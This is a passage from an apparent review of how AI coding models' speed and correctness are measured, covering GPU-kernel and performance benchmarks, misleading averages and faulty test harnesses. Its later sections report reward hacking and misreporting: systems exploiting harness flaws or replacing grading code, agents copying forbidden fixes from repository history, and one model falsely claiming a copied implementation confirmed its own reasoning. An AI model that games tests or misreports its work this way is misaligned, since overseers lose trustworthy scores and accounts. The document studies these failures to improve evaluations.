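The GPU can do both at once, so the larger figure is the limit. A time below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong, and a time just above it is suspicious because real kernels lose some time to overhead.

The same calculation shows that the largest speed-up Zhang and colleagues saw, a factor of 374 for the function ReLU, was not real. The kernel returned its input unchanged, which is correct for the positive numbers in the test. The task's array has 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading it and writing the result moves about 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 they used. A real speed-up of 374 would require a baseline of at least one second, hundreds of times longer than PyTorch should need for such a simple function.

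A correct program can have a time below the limit if it uses a method that needs fewer operations or if the task is trivial. Zhang and colleagues excluded three KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero, because a program can return zeros without doing the calculation.

The lab also warns about faulty synchronisation, for example when the harness times one queue while the kernel runs in another, and advises reading the code behind any very high score.

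Very short tasks can distort ordinary results too. Many KernelBench tasks originally took only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could make up most of the measurement. Suppose a task takes 13 microseconds, 5 of which are launch time. A kernel that does the actual work twice as fast takes 5 + 4 = 9 microseconds, a measured speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2. The lab resized the tasks in Levels 1 and 2 to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The ReLU task, for instance, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

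### Weak baselines inflate speed-ups

KernelBench's usual baseline is PyTorch in *eager* mode, which runs each operation separately. PyTorch also has a compiler, `torch.compile`, that can merge operations and often needs only one extra line of code. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports that the compiler alone makes tasks faster by an average factor of 1.22 at Level 1, 1.56 at Level 2 and 1.43 at Level 3. A generated kernel that is 1.4 times faster than eager mode on a typical Level 2 task would therefore be slower than the compiler's version.

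Either eager mode or the compiler can be the stronger baseline, depending on the task. Ouyang and colleagues tested the same kernels, written by OpenAI's o1, against several baselines. On Level 2, 24% of the kernels beat eager mode, 19% beat the compiler's default setting and 8% beat a more aggressive setting. On Level 1, only 10% beat eager mode but 28% beat the default compiler, because the compiler adds a delay that matters in very short tasks. The fairest baseline for each task is the fastest version that a user could easily get.

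The baseline's number format also affects the measured speed-up. Recent NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices much faster in TF32, a slightly less precise format that PyTorch users can switch on with one setting. KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off, so a kernel can appear much faster just by turning it on. Zhang and colleagues switched it on for the baseline and also tested the kernels on more varied inputs. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, though its kernels hadn't changed. At Level 2, the new baseline alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it to 0.85. These figures use the fastest correct kernel out of five, so they overstate the speed-up to expect from a first attempt.

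The TF32 baseline can be unfair to a kernel that keeps full precision, because the baseline gains speed by being less accurate. Both programs should use the same precision, as in *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026), which compares eager mode with the compiler at full precision. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their test in BF16, a format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. GPT-5.5's average at Level 2 was then 1.63, so its loss in the main test doesn't mean its kernels are always slower than PyTorch.

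A speed-up measured on one GPU may not apply to another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) compared kernels' speed-ups across several GPUs. A typical kernel's highest speed-up was 2.15 times its lowest, and in one case the difference was 21.4 times. The share of correct kernels that were slower than PyTorch ranged from 18% on one GPU to 76% on another.

### fast_p and the trouble with averages

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a score that covers both correctness and speed. They defined fast_p as the share of all tasks for which the generated program is correct and more than p times faster than the baseline:

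fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and a speed-up greater than p) / (number of tasks).

Suppose a model attempts five tasks. Four of its programs are correct, with speed-ups of 3, 1.2, 1 and 0.8. The fifth has a speed-up of 50 but is wrong, so it never counts. Then fast_0 is 80%, which is the functional pass rate. The score falls to 40% for fast_1, because a speed-up of exactly 1 doesn't count, and to 20% for fast_2.

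The weakness of fast_p is its sharp threshold. A program with a speed-up of 1.001 counts as much towards fast_1 as one with a speed-up of 10. In *KernelBenchX*, 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch and the median speed-up was 1.0008, so about 3% had speed-ups between 1 and 1.0008, a difference too small to measure reliably. Reporting fast_p for several thresholds, such as 1, 1.1 and 2, shows whether the gains are large enough to matter.

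An average shows the size of the gains, but a single result can dominate it. Suppose 99 programs run exactly as fast as the baseline, and a fault in the harness gives the hundredth a speed-up of 100. The arithmetic mean is (99 × 1 + 100) / 100 = 1.99, which suggests that the model nearly doubles the speed of code. The geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of all 100 values, is 1.05, and the median is 1.

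The geometric mean also treats gains and losses symmetrically. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gives the example of one program that takes twice as long as the baseline and another that takes half as long. Their speed-ups are 0.5 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.25 and a geometric mean of 1. But the user can still lose time when the geometric mean is 1. If both baselines take one second, the new programs take 2 and 0.5 seconds, so the total rises from 2 seconds to 2.5. The overall speed-up is then 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, the harmonic mean of the two speed-ups.

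The geometric mean can't correct for many false results. If ten of the hundred programs had a false speed-up of 100, the mean would be 1.58. The only remedy is to find and remove the false results.

An average also depends on which tasks it includes. Sarıkayak and colleagues report an arithmetic mean of 25.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a coding agent, which they attribute to individual cases. This mean covers only the 15 of 102 tasks with a measurable change in speed. Counting the other 87 as 1 would reduce it to 4.6. An average over successful programs should therefore always appear beside the share of tasks it covers.

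### Memory is part of the cost

A program can often run faster by using more memory. In the ZIP endpoint, a set of 100,000 names takes only a few megabytes more than the list alone and avoids billions of comparisons. But a faster version can also need more memory than the server has. If a server has 4 GB free and handles 20 uploads at once, each using 100 MB, a version that is twice as fast but uses three times the memory would need 6 GB and could crash the server.

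Speed benchmarks seldom measure memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did. Using more memory doesn't guarantee a faster kernel. One kernel by Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's data in advance to save time later, but PyTorch's library already handled this efficiently. The kernel used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of its speed.

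*SWE-Opt* reports both peak memory use and average memory use over the running time. The peak determines whether a program fits in memory, while the average also reflects how long the program occupies that memory. A program that needs 1 GB for one second out of ten and almost nothing otherwise averages about 0.1 GB, while one that holds 1 GB throughout averages 1 GB. The harness measures memory in a separate run because tracking it slows the program down.

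## How fast first-attempt code is

Most speed benchmarks give a model a working program to make faster. An ordinary request, however, is for new code and often doesn't mention speed. Only the function-level benchmarks come close to that case, and their results cover older models. For larger programs, the evidence shows how well a model optimises when that is its only task, and it probably does worse when speed is secondary.

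### Functions written in a single answer

Le and colleagues had three models write a solution to each of their 1,538 Python tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the model's code was significantly faster than the benchmark's ordinary solution:

| Model | On the benchmarks' own inputs | On more demanding inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 17–18% |
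| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 44–45% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the ordinary solutions more often than the benchmarks' optimised solutions did. Counting wins on either set of inputs, the optimised solutions beat the ordinary ones on 27% to 28% of the tasks. The comparison is too favourable to Claude on EffiBench, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the optimised solutions there. But on Mercury, where people wrote the optimised solutions, Claude beat the ordinary solutions on 45% to 48% of the tasks, and the optimised solutions did so on about 21%.

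Claude's code for the other 55% of tasks isn't necessarily slow, because some of the ordinary solutions leave little to improve.

Language models can compare less favourably on average running time. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 20 models on 298 LeetCode tasks that all of them had solved. The human code took 74 milliseconds on average, DeepSeek-V3's took 76 and GPT-4 Turbo's took 148. A few very slow answers can produce a high average even if most are fast.

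### SWE-Opt: one answer against an agent

The 102 tasks in SWE-Opt come from changes that the developers of pandas, scikit-learn and xarray labelled as performance improvements. In a typical task, the library has 197,000 lines and the expert edited 40 lines across three files. The task description names the slow function and the inputs that matter, but gives no hint of the solution.

Sarıkayak and colleagues tested models in two ways. In the single-answer test, the prompt included the files the expert had changed, and the model wrote one patch without running anything. In the agent test, the model had to find the files itself, but it could run commands and revise its work for up to 50 steps. It never saw the performance tests.

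| | Single answer: tasks with a measurable change | Average speed-up on those tasks | Agent: tasks with a measurable change | Average speed-up on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 0.69 | 15 | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 6.67 | 15 | 25.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 13 | 1.27 | 18 | 1.29 |

The experts' changes had a measurable effect on 95 tasks, with an average speed-up of 15.5. The paper's "pass rate" is the share of tasks with any measurable change, including slowdowns. With one answer per task, GPT-5.2 "passed" four tasks, and its code for those four was slower on average than the original.

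Tools helped most with correctness. The six models that gave single answers wrote correct patches for 19% to 79% of the tasks, while the three agents managed 84% to 94%. The paper concludes that the agents' code was more correct but no faster. This slightly understates the improvement, since GPT-5.2 went from four measurable changes to 15. But the gains were small. If every other task counts as unchanged, the average speed-up over all 102 tasks is 1.03 for GPT-5.2 and 1.05 for Gemini 3.1 Flash.

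One of the extreme cases behind Claude Sonnet 4.6's high averages is a sliding-window calculation. The model's single answer made it around 100 times faster on the largest inputs, but much less so on small ones, and used about a sixteenth of the memory. The single-answer results also depend oddly on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 13 measurable changes when a text search chose the files, but two when it received exactly the right files.

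The experts' 95 out of 102 isn't a fair target for a first attempt, because the researchers built the benchmark from improvements that had already succeeded and left out the same developers' failed attempts.

### Agents with a workload to time

Agents do better when they have a workload to time. GSO, a benchmark of 102 tasks from ten projects, counts a task as solved if one attempt is correct and achieves at least 95% of the human speed-up. Claude Opus 4.7 solves 44.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 40.2%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* results page. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solves 7%. The benchmark's maintainers also publish scores that penalise shortcuts, but these figures appear to be the unadjusted ones.

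SWE-fficiency's official scores look much worse than the results on individual tasks. For each task, the benchmark divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's, so a ratio of 1 means that the two are equal. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 0.155 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the agent's median ratio is 1.006 and it beats the expert on 258 of the 498 tasks.

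The discrepancy comes from the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/ratio. The benchmark sets the lowest possible ratio at 0.001, so a single task can add up to 1,000 to that sum. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored the minimum on the other would get 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks carry 59% to 83% of the weight in the submissions they compared. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose to 0.952.

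Many of the human improvements also fail to meet their benchmark's own rules consistently. Chen and colleagues reran them three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Only 39 of GSO's 102 met the rules every time, along with 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 and 11 of the 140 in a third benchmark, SWE-Perf. The median human change in SWE-Perf reduced the running time by 0.03%, so an agent can match it with almost no speedup.

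Several attempts together solve many more tasks than a single attempt. On the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained after the rerun, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert on 384 (85%). This result takes the best of ten submissions from different models, so it is weak evidence about a first attempt, but it suggests that current methods can achieve most of the expert speed-ups. On 65 of the other 66 tasks, at least one submission was correct and faster than the original code, but not as fast as the expert's.

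That fits one of the explanations in *PerfAgent* (2026), that agents often stop after the first improvement. The paper also reports that they miss the real bottleneck because they make poor use of profilers, which show where a program spends its time. In a small pilot in *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), restarting an agent from a written summary of its earlier work sometimes produced a further speed-up.

### Eight hours for a first attempt

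The most recent large comparison is *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which has 32 tasks based on scientific programs, such as a simulation of the airflow around a wing. An agent has eight hours to edit, build and time the program, and it can run a public test any number of times. A private test, often with larger inputs, then scores the final version. This still counts as one-shot, though few users who ask for fast code expect to wait eight hours.

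| Model and agent harness | Average running time saved | Tasks at least 1.25 times faster | Tasks at least twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Code | 67.4% | 100% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 59.4% | 84.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex | 49.2% | 78.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 47.2% | 75.0% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 37.9% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
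| Hy3, Claude Code | 25.5% | 37.5% | 28.1% |

Incorrect programs and slower ones count as saving no time. Claude Opus 5.5 saved 65.6% of the time on 29 tasks, and Anthropic's safety system stopped its other three runs. Across all 16 agents tested, 92% of the programs were correct, so the agents differ mainly in how much time they save.

These results are far better than those on SWE-Opt, but the models are newer, the time limit is longer and the starting programs are different. Liu and colleagues note that the original developers had tuned some of the programs more than others, and a poorly tuned program is easy to speed up. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another November benchmark, also shows large gains, with geometric mean speed-ups over 18 optimisation tasks of 5.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, 5.5 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 4.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Its scoring counts any function that became slower as unchanged,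 which raises the averages somewhat.

Some of the problems in Accelerate Bench would be nearly impossible to notice without running the code:

- The same source code for GROMACS, a molecular simulator, ran 2.1 times faster than the baseline with one combination of build settings and four threads. With one thread it was slower than the baseline.
- A version of the fluid simulator Palabos took 11 minutes with its default number of threads, because it detected all 192 processors of the host machine, and 1.5 seconds with four.
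- DeepSeek V4 Flash optimised a matrix routine that the program never called. It discovered this when it compared the old and new executables and found them identical.
- A compiler setting meant to speed up the physics program SIESTA changed 662 of 868 output values until the agent turned off one of the optimisations it had enabled.

The benefit of timing code is hard to measure. In 480 runs with five of the weaker models, code was correct and at least 1.25 times faster in 12% of the runs where the agent never timed anything, 37% of those where it did and 45% of those where it used a profiler. But how often agents timed their code varied by task and model. After adjusting for this, Liu and colleagues estimated that timing saved 4.4 points of running time, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 12.8.

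In a controlled experiment, *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same short numerical programs with and without a tool that reports the speed-up. Code written without the tool ran at 0.88 times the speed of code written with it, though the agents used about 40% fewer tokens, weighted by cost. Giving agents that had the tool extra submissions made no difference. The models were open-weight, such as Kimi K2.7, and stronger models might need the tool less.

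Budanaz and colleagues also show that a single run is weak evidence of how fast a model's code is. They gave Qwen3.8-27B the same text-search task 20 times. Across those runs, the model used four algorithms, and the speed-ups ranged from 0.51 to 100. A user who makes the request once could get either extreme.

### Programs for graphics processors

In the first KernelBench results, from early 2025, o1's single attempts usually failed to beat ordinary PyTorch. Ouyang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 beat PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks with one answer, and on 72% after ten rounds of feedback from error messages and profiler output.

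Later in 2025, Baronio and colleagues built that kind of revision into the training of a model called Kevin. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, and the mean speed-up over PyTorch from 0.53 to 1.10. Before training, the model's kernels were about half as fast as the PyTorch code they were meant to replace.

Stricter tests make the 2026 results look modest, as GPT-5.5's average of 0.88 on KernelBench-Verified showed. Code that companies actually run is harder still to beat. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) compares kernels by Claude Opus 4.7 with production code for three operations used in language models:

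| Operation | Speed relative to production code | With an added optimisation system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| A compressed form of attention | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| A recurrent alternative to attention | 0.04 | 1.31 |

In the last case, the model used PyTorch instead of writing the kernel in the required language. When the same model worked within a system designed for optimisation, its code ran faster than the production code on all three operations. The sample is small, with only one input size per operation, but the result suggests that the model can write faster code than its first version.

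How good a result looks also depends on the expert code it is compared with. *KernelShift* (2026) reports results for short programs on an Arm processor rather than a graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.8, as an agent in Claude Code, wrote code 1.6 to 2.6 times as fast as the experts' in three groups of tasks. In the fourth, where the expert code came from Arm's KleidiAI library, its code was 0.70 times as fast. The KleidiAI code runs at 43% of the hardware's limit, while some of the expert code that the agents beat runs at 7% to 8%.

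### Repair by degeneration

An agent that runs its code will find bugs and fix them before it submits, but the fixes can make the code slower. Suppose a GPU program adds up a million numbers using thousands of threads, but two threads sometimes overwrite each other's partial sums. The agent should coordinate the threads, but it may instead have a single thread add all the numbers. The program would then be correct and pass every functional test, but leave nearly the whole processor unused. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) calls this "repair by degeneration".

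In one study, seven models had up to five attempts to repair each of 213 broken GPU programs that models had written. When any correct program counted as a repair, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5%. When the program also had to be at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference version, its score fell to 15.5%. MiniMax M2.7's score fell from 13.5% to 5.0%.

This fall overstates the problem, since a repair that preserves the original speed could still miss the 1.5 threshold. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at repairs that succeeded only after a failed first try. About a third of these were slower than the reference, ranging from 9% to 56% across models. Some of that may be because programs that need several tries are presumably harder. Even so, a user who sees only that the repaired program works can't tell that it has become slower.

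More rounds of repair aren't always better than fresh attempts. Li and colleagues compared five successive revisions with five fresh attempts at the same broken program. Four models did better with revision, by up to 9.9 points. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, did 5.6 points better with fresh attempts, perhaps because a fresh attempt doesn't build on an earlier wrong idea.

### Fast and secure at the same time

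None of these speed benchmarks tests the code against attacks, and the main security benchmarks, from CWEval to SusVibes, don't compute a speed-up. CWEval comes closest because it sets a time limit on hostile input, but that can't distinguish a fast program from one just fast enough to pass. The separate speed and security scores can't be combined either, because they come from different programs.

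Speed and security are often connected, and sometimes the secure version is also the fast one. Take a regular expression that should accept a line of words separated by single spaces:

- `^(\w+\s?)+$` works, and on ordinary text it finishes almost instantly.
- `^\w+(\s\w+)*\s?$` accepts exactly the same lines.

The first pattern has the same flaw as `(a+)+$`. If a simple matching engine tries 50 million groupings per second, it needs about 11 seconds to reject 30 letters followed by an exclamation mark, and about three hours to reject 40 letters followed by one. The second pattern allows only one way to match each word, so the engine rejects either input after a few dozen steps.

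The two patterns would perform equally well in a speed test on ordinary text. Larger inputs wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference, because even a million valid words cause no slowdown, while one short hostile line does. Go's standard library guarantees that matching time grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but Python's doesn't. That guarantee matters more now that some of the newest models write code that lets the caller supply the pattern.

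Removing a check creates a real conflict between speed and security. A safe version of the ZIP endpoint could include these lines for each file:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(DEST, name))
if not path.startswith(DEST + "/"):
    abort(400)
```

The function `realpath` queries the operating system about each folder in the path. If that takes 20 microseconds per file, an archive of 100,000 files takes two extra seconds. A model told to make the endpoint faster could delete the check, pass every functional test and score better on speed. Any stranger could then overwrite `app.py` again. The model could instead keep the protection and save most of the time with `normpath`, which resolves the `..` using only the path's text. That is enough here as long as the upload folder contains no links to other folders.

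It is unclear how often models delete checks to make code faster. The closest evidence is the removal of input checks in the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS experiments, but the instructions to GPT-4o combined speed with several other aims, so the request for speed may not have been the cause.

Current speed benchmarks would probably miss such a deletion. HPCAgent-Bench, for example, draws its hidden test inputs from the range that each task declares valid, so a program without protection against invalid input still gives the right answer on all of them and runs slightly faster.

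## False results from faulty test harnesses and known answers

A high score is evidence of ability only if the harness ran the submitted program, checked its output and timed the real work, and if the model worked out the answer during the test. Weak tests and timing noise can raise or lower a score, but the faults in this section nearly always raise it, and some affect every task in a benchmark.

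The same false result can have different causes. In an *accidental error*, a program is broken and the harness misses it. In *exploitation*, an agent gets the score by a forbidden or unintended route, such as changing the output of the tests. In *contamination*, the model saw the solution during training. The UK's AI Security Institute calls exploitation "cheating", which its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines as any shortcut outside the scope of the task or against its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

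### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to turn PyTorch operations into GPU kernels and then speed them up. It generates kernels in batches and keeps the correct ones. The prompt for each new batch includes up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. Sakana advertised speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

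The paper's results were more modest. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks. The median speed-up was 1.52 times on those 186 tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. Speed-ups of 50 times or more came from particular operations, such as multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, so anyone could test them.

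Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that within days, a user of the social network X measured a threefold slowdown instead of the speed-up Sakana had claimed. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle mistake in the code. He added that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given wildly different results, which should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana admitted the problem on Friday 21 February, one day after the date on the paper. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and had also found ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the harness more robust and promised a revised paper.

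In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they considered compromised. This is close to the original 1.52 but doesn't confirm it, because 1.49 is an average from a new run and 1.52 is a median over successful tasks.

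The researchers excluded close to 90 of the 200 tasks. In some, the outputs were all close to zero or hardly changed with the input. In most, a language model had judged the PyTorch baseline to be inefficient. Two of their examples show how a kernel can get a misleading speed-up while returning the right numbers:

- One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which contains only zeros outside its diagonal. The baseline did a full multiplication, zeros included. The kernel scaled each row by one number and was 51 times as fast, but a PyTorch user could do the same in one line.
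- Another task averages several channels into one value and then applies softmax, a function that rescales a set of numbers so that they add up to 1. With only one number in the set, the answer is always 1. The kernel used the constant 1 and was 124 times as fast.

Even a stricter correctness test would have accepted both kernels, because the fault was in the tasks. The Scaling Intelligence Lab has since repaired KernelBench tasks in which a softmax follows an average over everything, so their output now depends on the input.

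Sakana's new harness tests each kernel with several starting states and input shapes, and times it in more than one way. It also uses language models to review kernels before they run. In tests, these reviewers were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, which is accurate enough to discard bad candidates early but not to certify a speed-up.

The original archive remains usable after filtering. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its system with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, it used Sakana's fastest correct kernel, moving to the next fastest if a review found that the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

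A search like Sakana's can exploit a flaw in the checks by accident. Suppose one kernel in a thousand is wrong but passes the checks and appears very fast. A user who asks for one kernel will probably never see it, but a system that generates thousands and keeps the fastest will select it, show it to the models as a good example and report it as the best result.

### A kernel that read uninitialised memory

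In January 2026, an agent at Wafer, a company that works on generated GPU code, wrote a broken kernel that appeared to run 104.89 times as fast as PyTorch. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains how the kernel passed the checks.

The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, a step that randomly drops values during training, and a softmax. It ran on an AMD MI300X, which gives each group of GPU threads up to 65,536 bytes of fast shared memory. The main array filled all of it, and two small arrays took the kernel 256 bytes over the limit. AMD's software should have refused to run the kernel, but the version Wafer used launched it anyway, and the kernel returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

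The correctness check accepted the garbage because the tolerance was too large for this task. The softmax produced 16,384 values that summed to 1, so their average was about 0.00006. The check allowed an error of 0.001, about 16 times that average.

Wafer became suspicious because the time was too short for such a large multiplication. It retested the kernel by hand, and the kernel passed again. The harness already ran each kernel several times to detect timing tricks, but it discarded the outputs. Wafer added a *determinism check*, which compares those outputs and rejects the kernel if a single bit differs. This kernel's garbage output depended on what was in memory, so it changed from run to run. A newer version of AMD's software also will not launch the kernel.

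The determinism check catches this error but not every wrong kernel. A kernel that always returns zeros gives identical outputs and passes. A correct kernel can fail if rounding changes the last digits of its output between runs. The tolerance needs a separate fix, such as a limit proportional to the expected values.

Wafer calls the case reward hacking, but its account contains no sign that the agent was trying to get around the test. A small byte-counting mistake is enough to explain what happened.

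### Recurring faults in kernel tests

The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists four patterns that it has seen repeatedly in KernelBench submissions. Each depends on an assumption that a harness can stop making:

| Assumption that failed | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A fast, correct result comes from a new kernel | The code called existing library routines | Search the code for such calls, or state that the task allows them |
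| The new kernel is the code that ran | The code defined a kernel but used a simpler routine | Record which kernels the GPU runs |
| The output memory holds only what the program wrote | The program did nothing, and the harness read the reference solution's result from the same memory | Overwrite the memory before each run |
| The clock covers all the work | Part of the work ran in a queue that the harness didn't time | Wait for the whole GPU to finish |

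The third pattern fits Sakana's description of a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check.

The first two patterns matter less to someone who only wants a fast program. Code that calls a good library may be what that person needs, and its measured speed-up can be real. The result is false only if it is used as evidence that the model can write kernels.

The lab also added a way to test kernels on more varied random inputs, including strictly positive numbers and sets with occasional extreme values. It reports that new exploits still appear after each repair.

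### When an agent can reach the grader

A coding agent has more ways to affect its own score, because it can create and change files on the machine where the tests will run. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an audit that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in April 2026. Their exploit agent scored about 100% on six of eight popular agent benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks.

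*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's harness, look for eight classes of flaw and write an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks tested, including all six for software or machine-learning engineering.

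| Benchmark | Assumption that failed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | Submitted code can't change the reported test results | Record results where the submitted code can't alter them |
| Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench | The agent leaves the test environment intact | Copy the agent's work into a clean environment before testing |
| FrontierSWE | Only the grader writes the file that contains the score | Keep that file where the agent can't write |
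| MLE-bench | A run without a score won't count as a success | Count a missing score as a failure |

SWE-bench's harness restores the original test files before grading, which prevents the overwriting that Zhu and colleagues found in SWE-Lancer. But it keeps other files the agent has added, including any configuration files that the test framework loads automatically. Code in such a file can change the results the framework reports.

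Blocking a known exploit was easy but often left the underlying weakness in place. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks, only four had less than half their original share of exploitable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on the four sounder benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro.

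Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. If the agent's code and the grader share an environment, or even a process, fixing one way to interfere with the grader leaves others open. Unit tests are hard to separate from the submitted code because they normally load it into their own process. A harness can avoid this problem by running the program in one container and testing it from another over a network connection, but this only works for programs that can be used over a network.

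The team's checklist for benchmark developers includes running an agent that does nothing, as Wu and colleagues did. This exposes tasks that give credit for no work, but it can't show whether an agent could tamper with the grader, so the checklist also includes deliberately attacking the whole evaluation.

The audit shows that exploits are possible, but the researchers told BenchJack to look for them, and nothing in the results suggests that the top-ranked models used them. The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the working exploits because it comes from a coding agent's own reports. But models sometimes cheat unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of evaluation runs, partly by replacing pieces of the grading code while it ran.

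### Fixes left in the workspace

An agent can also find the answer on the machine. Each SusVibes task came with the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of its files and still contained the historical fix.

Endor Labs found that Claude Opus 4.6 in the SWE-Agent harness used this history in 163 of the 200 tasks, although the instructions forbade it. According to Compagna, Endor Labs detects this from the agent's tool calls and the files it opened. This is strong evidence because the log contains the command that displayed the old version.

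The same shortcut has inflated a published score on SWE-bench. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4%, but Wang and colleagues report that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the repository's history. If those answers count as failures, the score is about 61%.

Endor Labs made its instructions stricter, and newer models mostly stopped reading the history. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports only one case in which that model, running in Claude Code, retrieved old code from the history and pasted it in. In four other tasks, the agent found a working copy of the code elsewhere. For the business software trytond, it copied a function character for character from a leftover build folder.

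An agent's own account of such a shortcut can be misleading. When Claude Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the missing code from the Python library Mako, it wrote that the copy confirmed an implementation it had already worked out. Compagna found no such reasoning earlier in the log.

Instructions can reduce this behaviour but don't reliably stop it. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the strictest prompt reduced cheating on a set of cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%. Removing the answer is safer. The harness can supply the project without its history, delete installed copies and old build folders, and block internet access during the run. Someone should then search the finished environment for distinctive lines from the fix, since a copy may remain.

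### Fixes remembered from training

A model that learned the fix in training can still reproduce it in a clean workspace. Endor Labs confirmed 38 cases of copied answers among Claude Fable 5's 200 runs in Claude Code, and classed 33 of them as recall from training. Across the full ranking as of June 2026, recall accounted for 137 of 182 confirmed cases.

Endor Labs infers recall because nobody can observe it directly. Software compares each submission with the published fix, searches the agent's log for signs of recall, and notes any pass on one of the over-strict tasks. A language model then examines every suspicious case.

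The best evidence that an agent already knew the answer is a detail it couldn't have found in the task or the project. In a task from the encryption library python-rsa, Claude Fable 5 wrote a comment with the correct CVE number, the public identifier of a known vulnerability, though the number wasn't in the materials. For NumPy, it reproduced all 34 lines of the published fix, including an oddly worded comment, after reading a single file. Both matches are very unlikely to be coincidences.

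Similar code alone is weaker evidence of recall. Two programmers could easily write the same `realpath` line for the ZIP endpoint, because there are few sensible ways to secure it. Claude Fable 5's solutions to tasks from jwcrypto and lxml were close to the published fixes but differed in several details, and the logs recorded how the agent had arrived at them. For jwcrypto, it had based a size limit on a similar one elsewhere in the project and on how far compressed data can expand. Endor Labs accepted both solutions but couldn't completely rule out recall.

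The method can also miss recall when a model remembers which check a fix added but writes it differently. But a model that copies a fix from memory might have solved the task without it. Claude Fable 5's rate on similar but unfamiliar tasks is therefore probably between 19.0%, its joint pass rate in Claude Code without the recalled fixes, and 31.8%, its rate with them, unless much of the recall went undetected.

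Such corrections can change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor first appeared to lead with a joint rate of 24.7%, but its rate fell to 20.7% after Endor Labs' review, which put it behind GPT-5.5.

Solutions recalled from training data don't show how a model will do on a new request, which has no published fix to recall. Recall is still acceptable in ordinary work, since a user whose model applies NumPy's own fix for a bug gets secure code.

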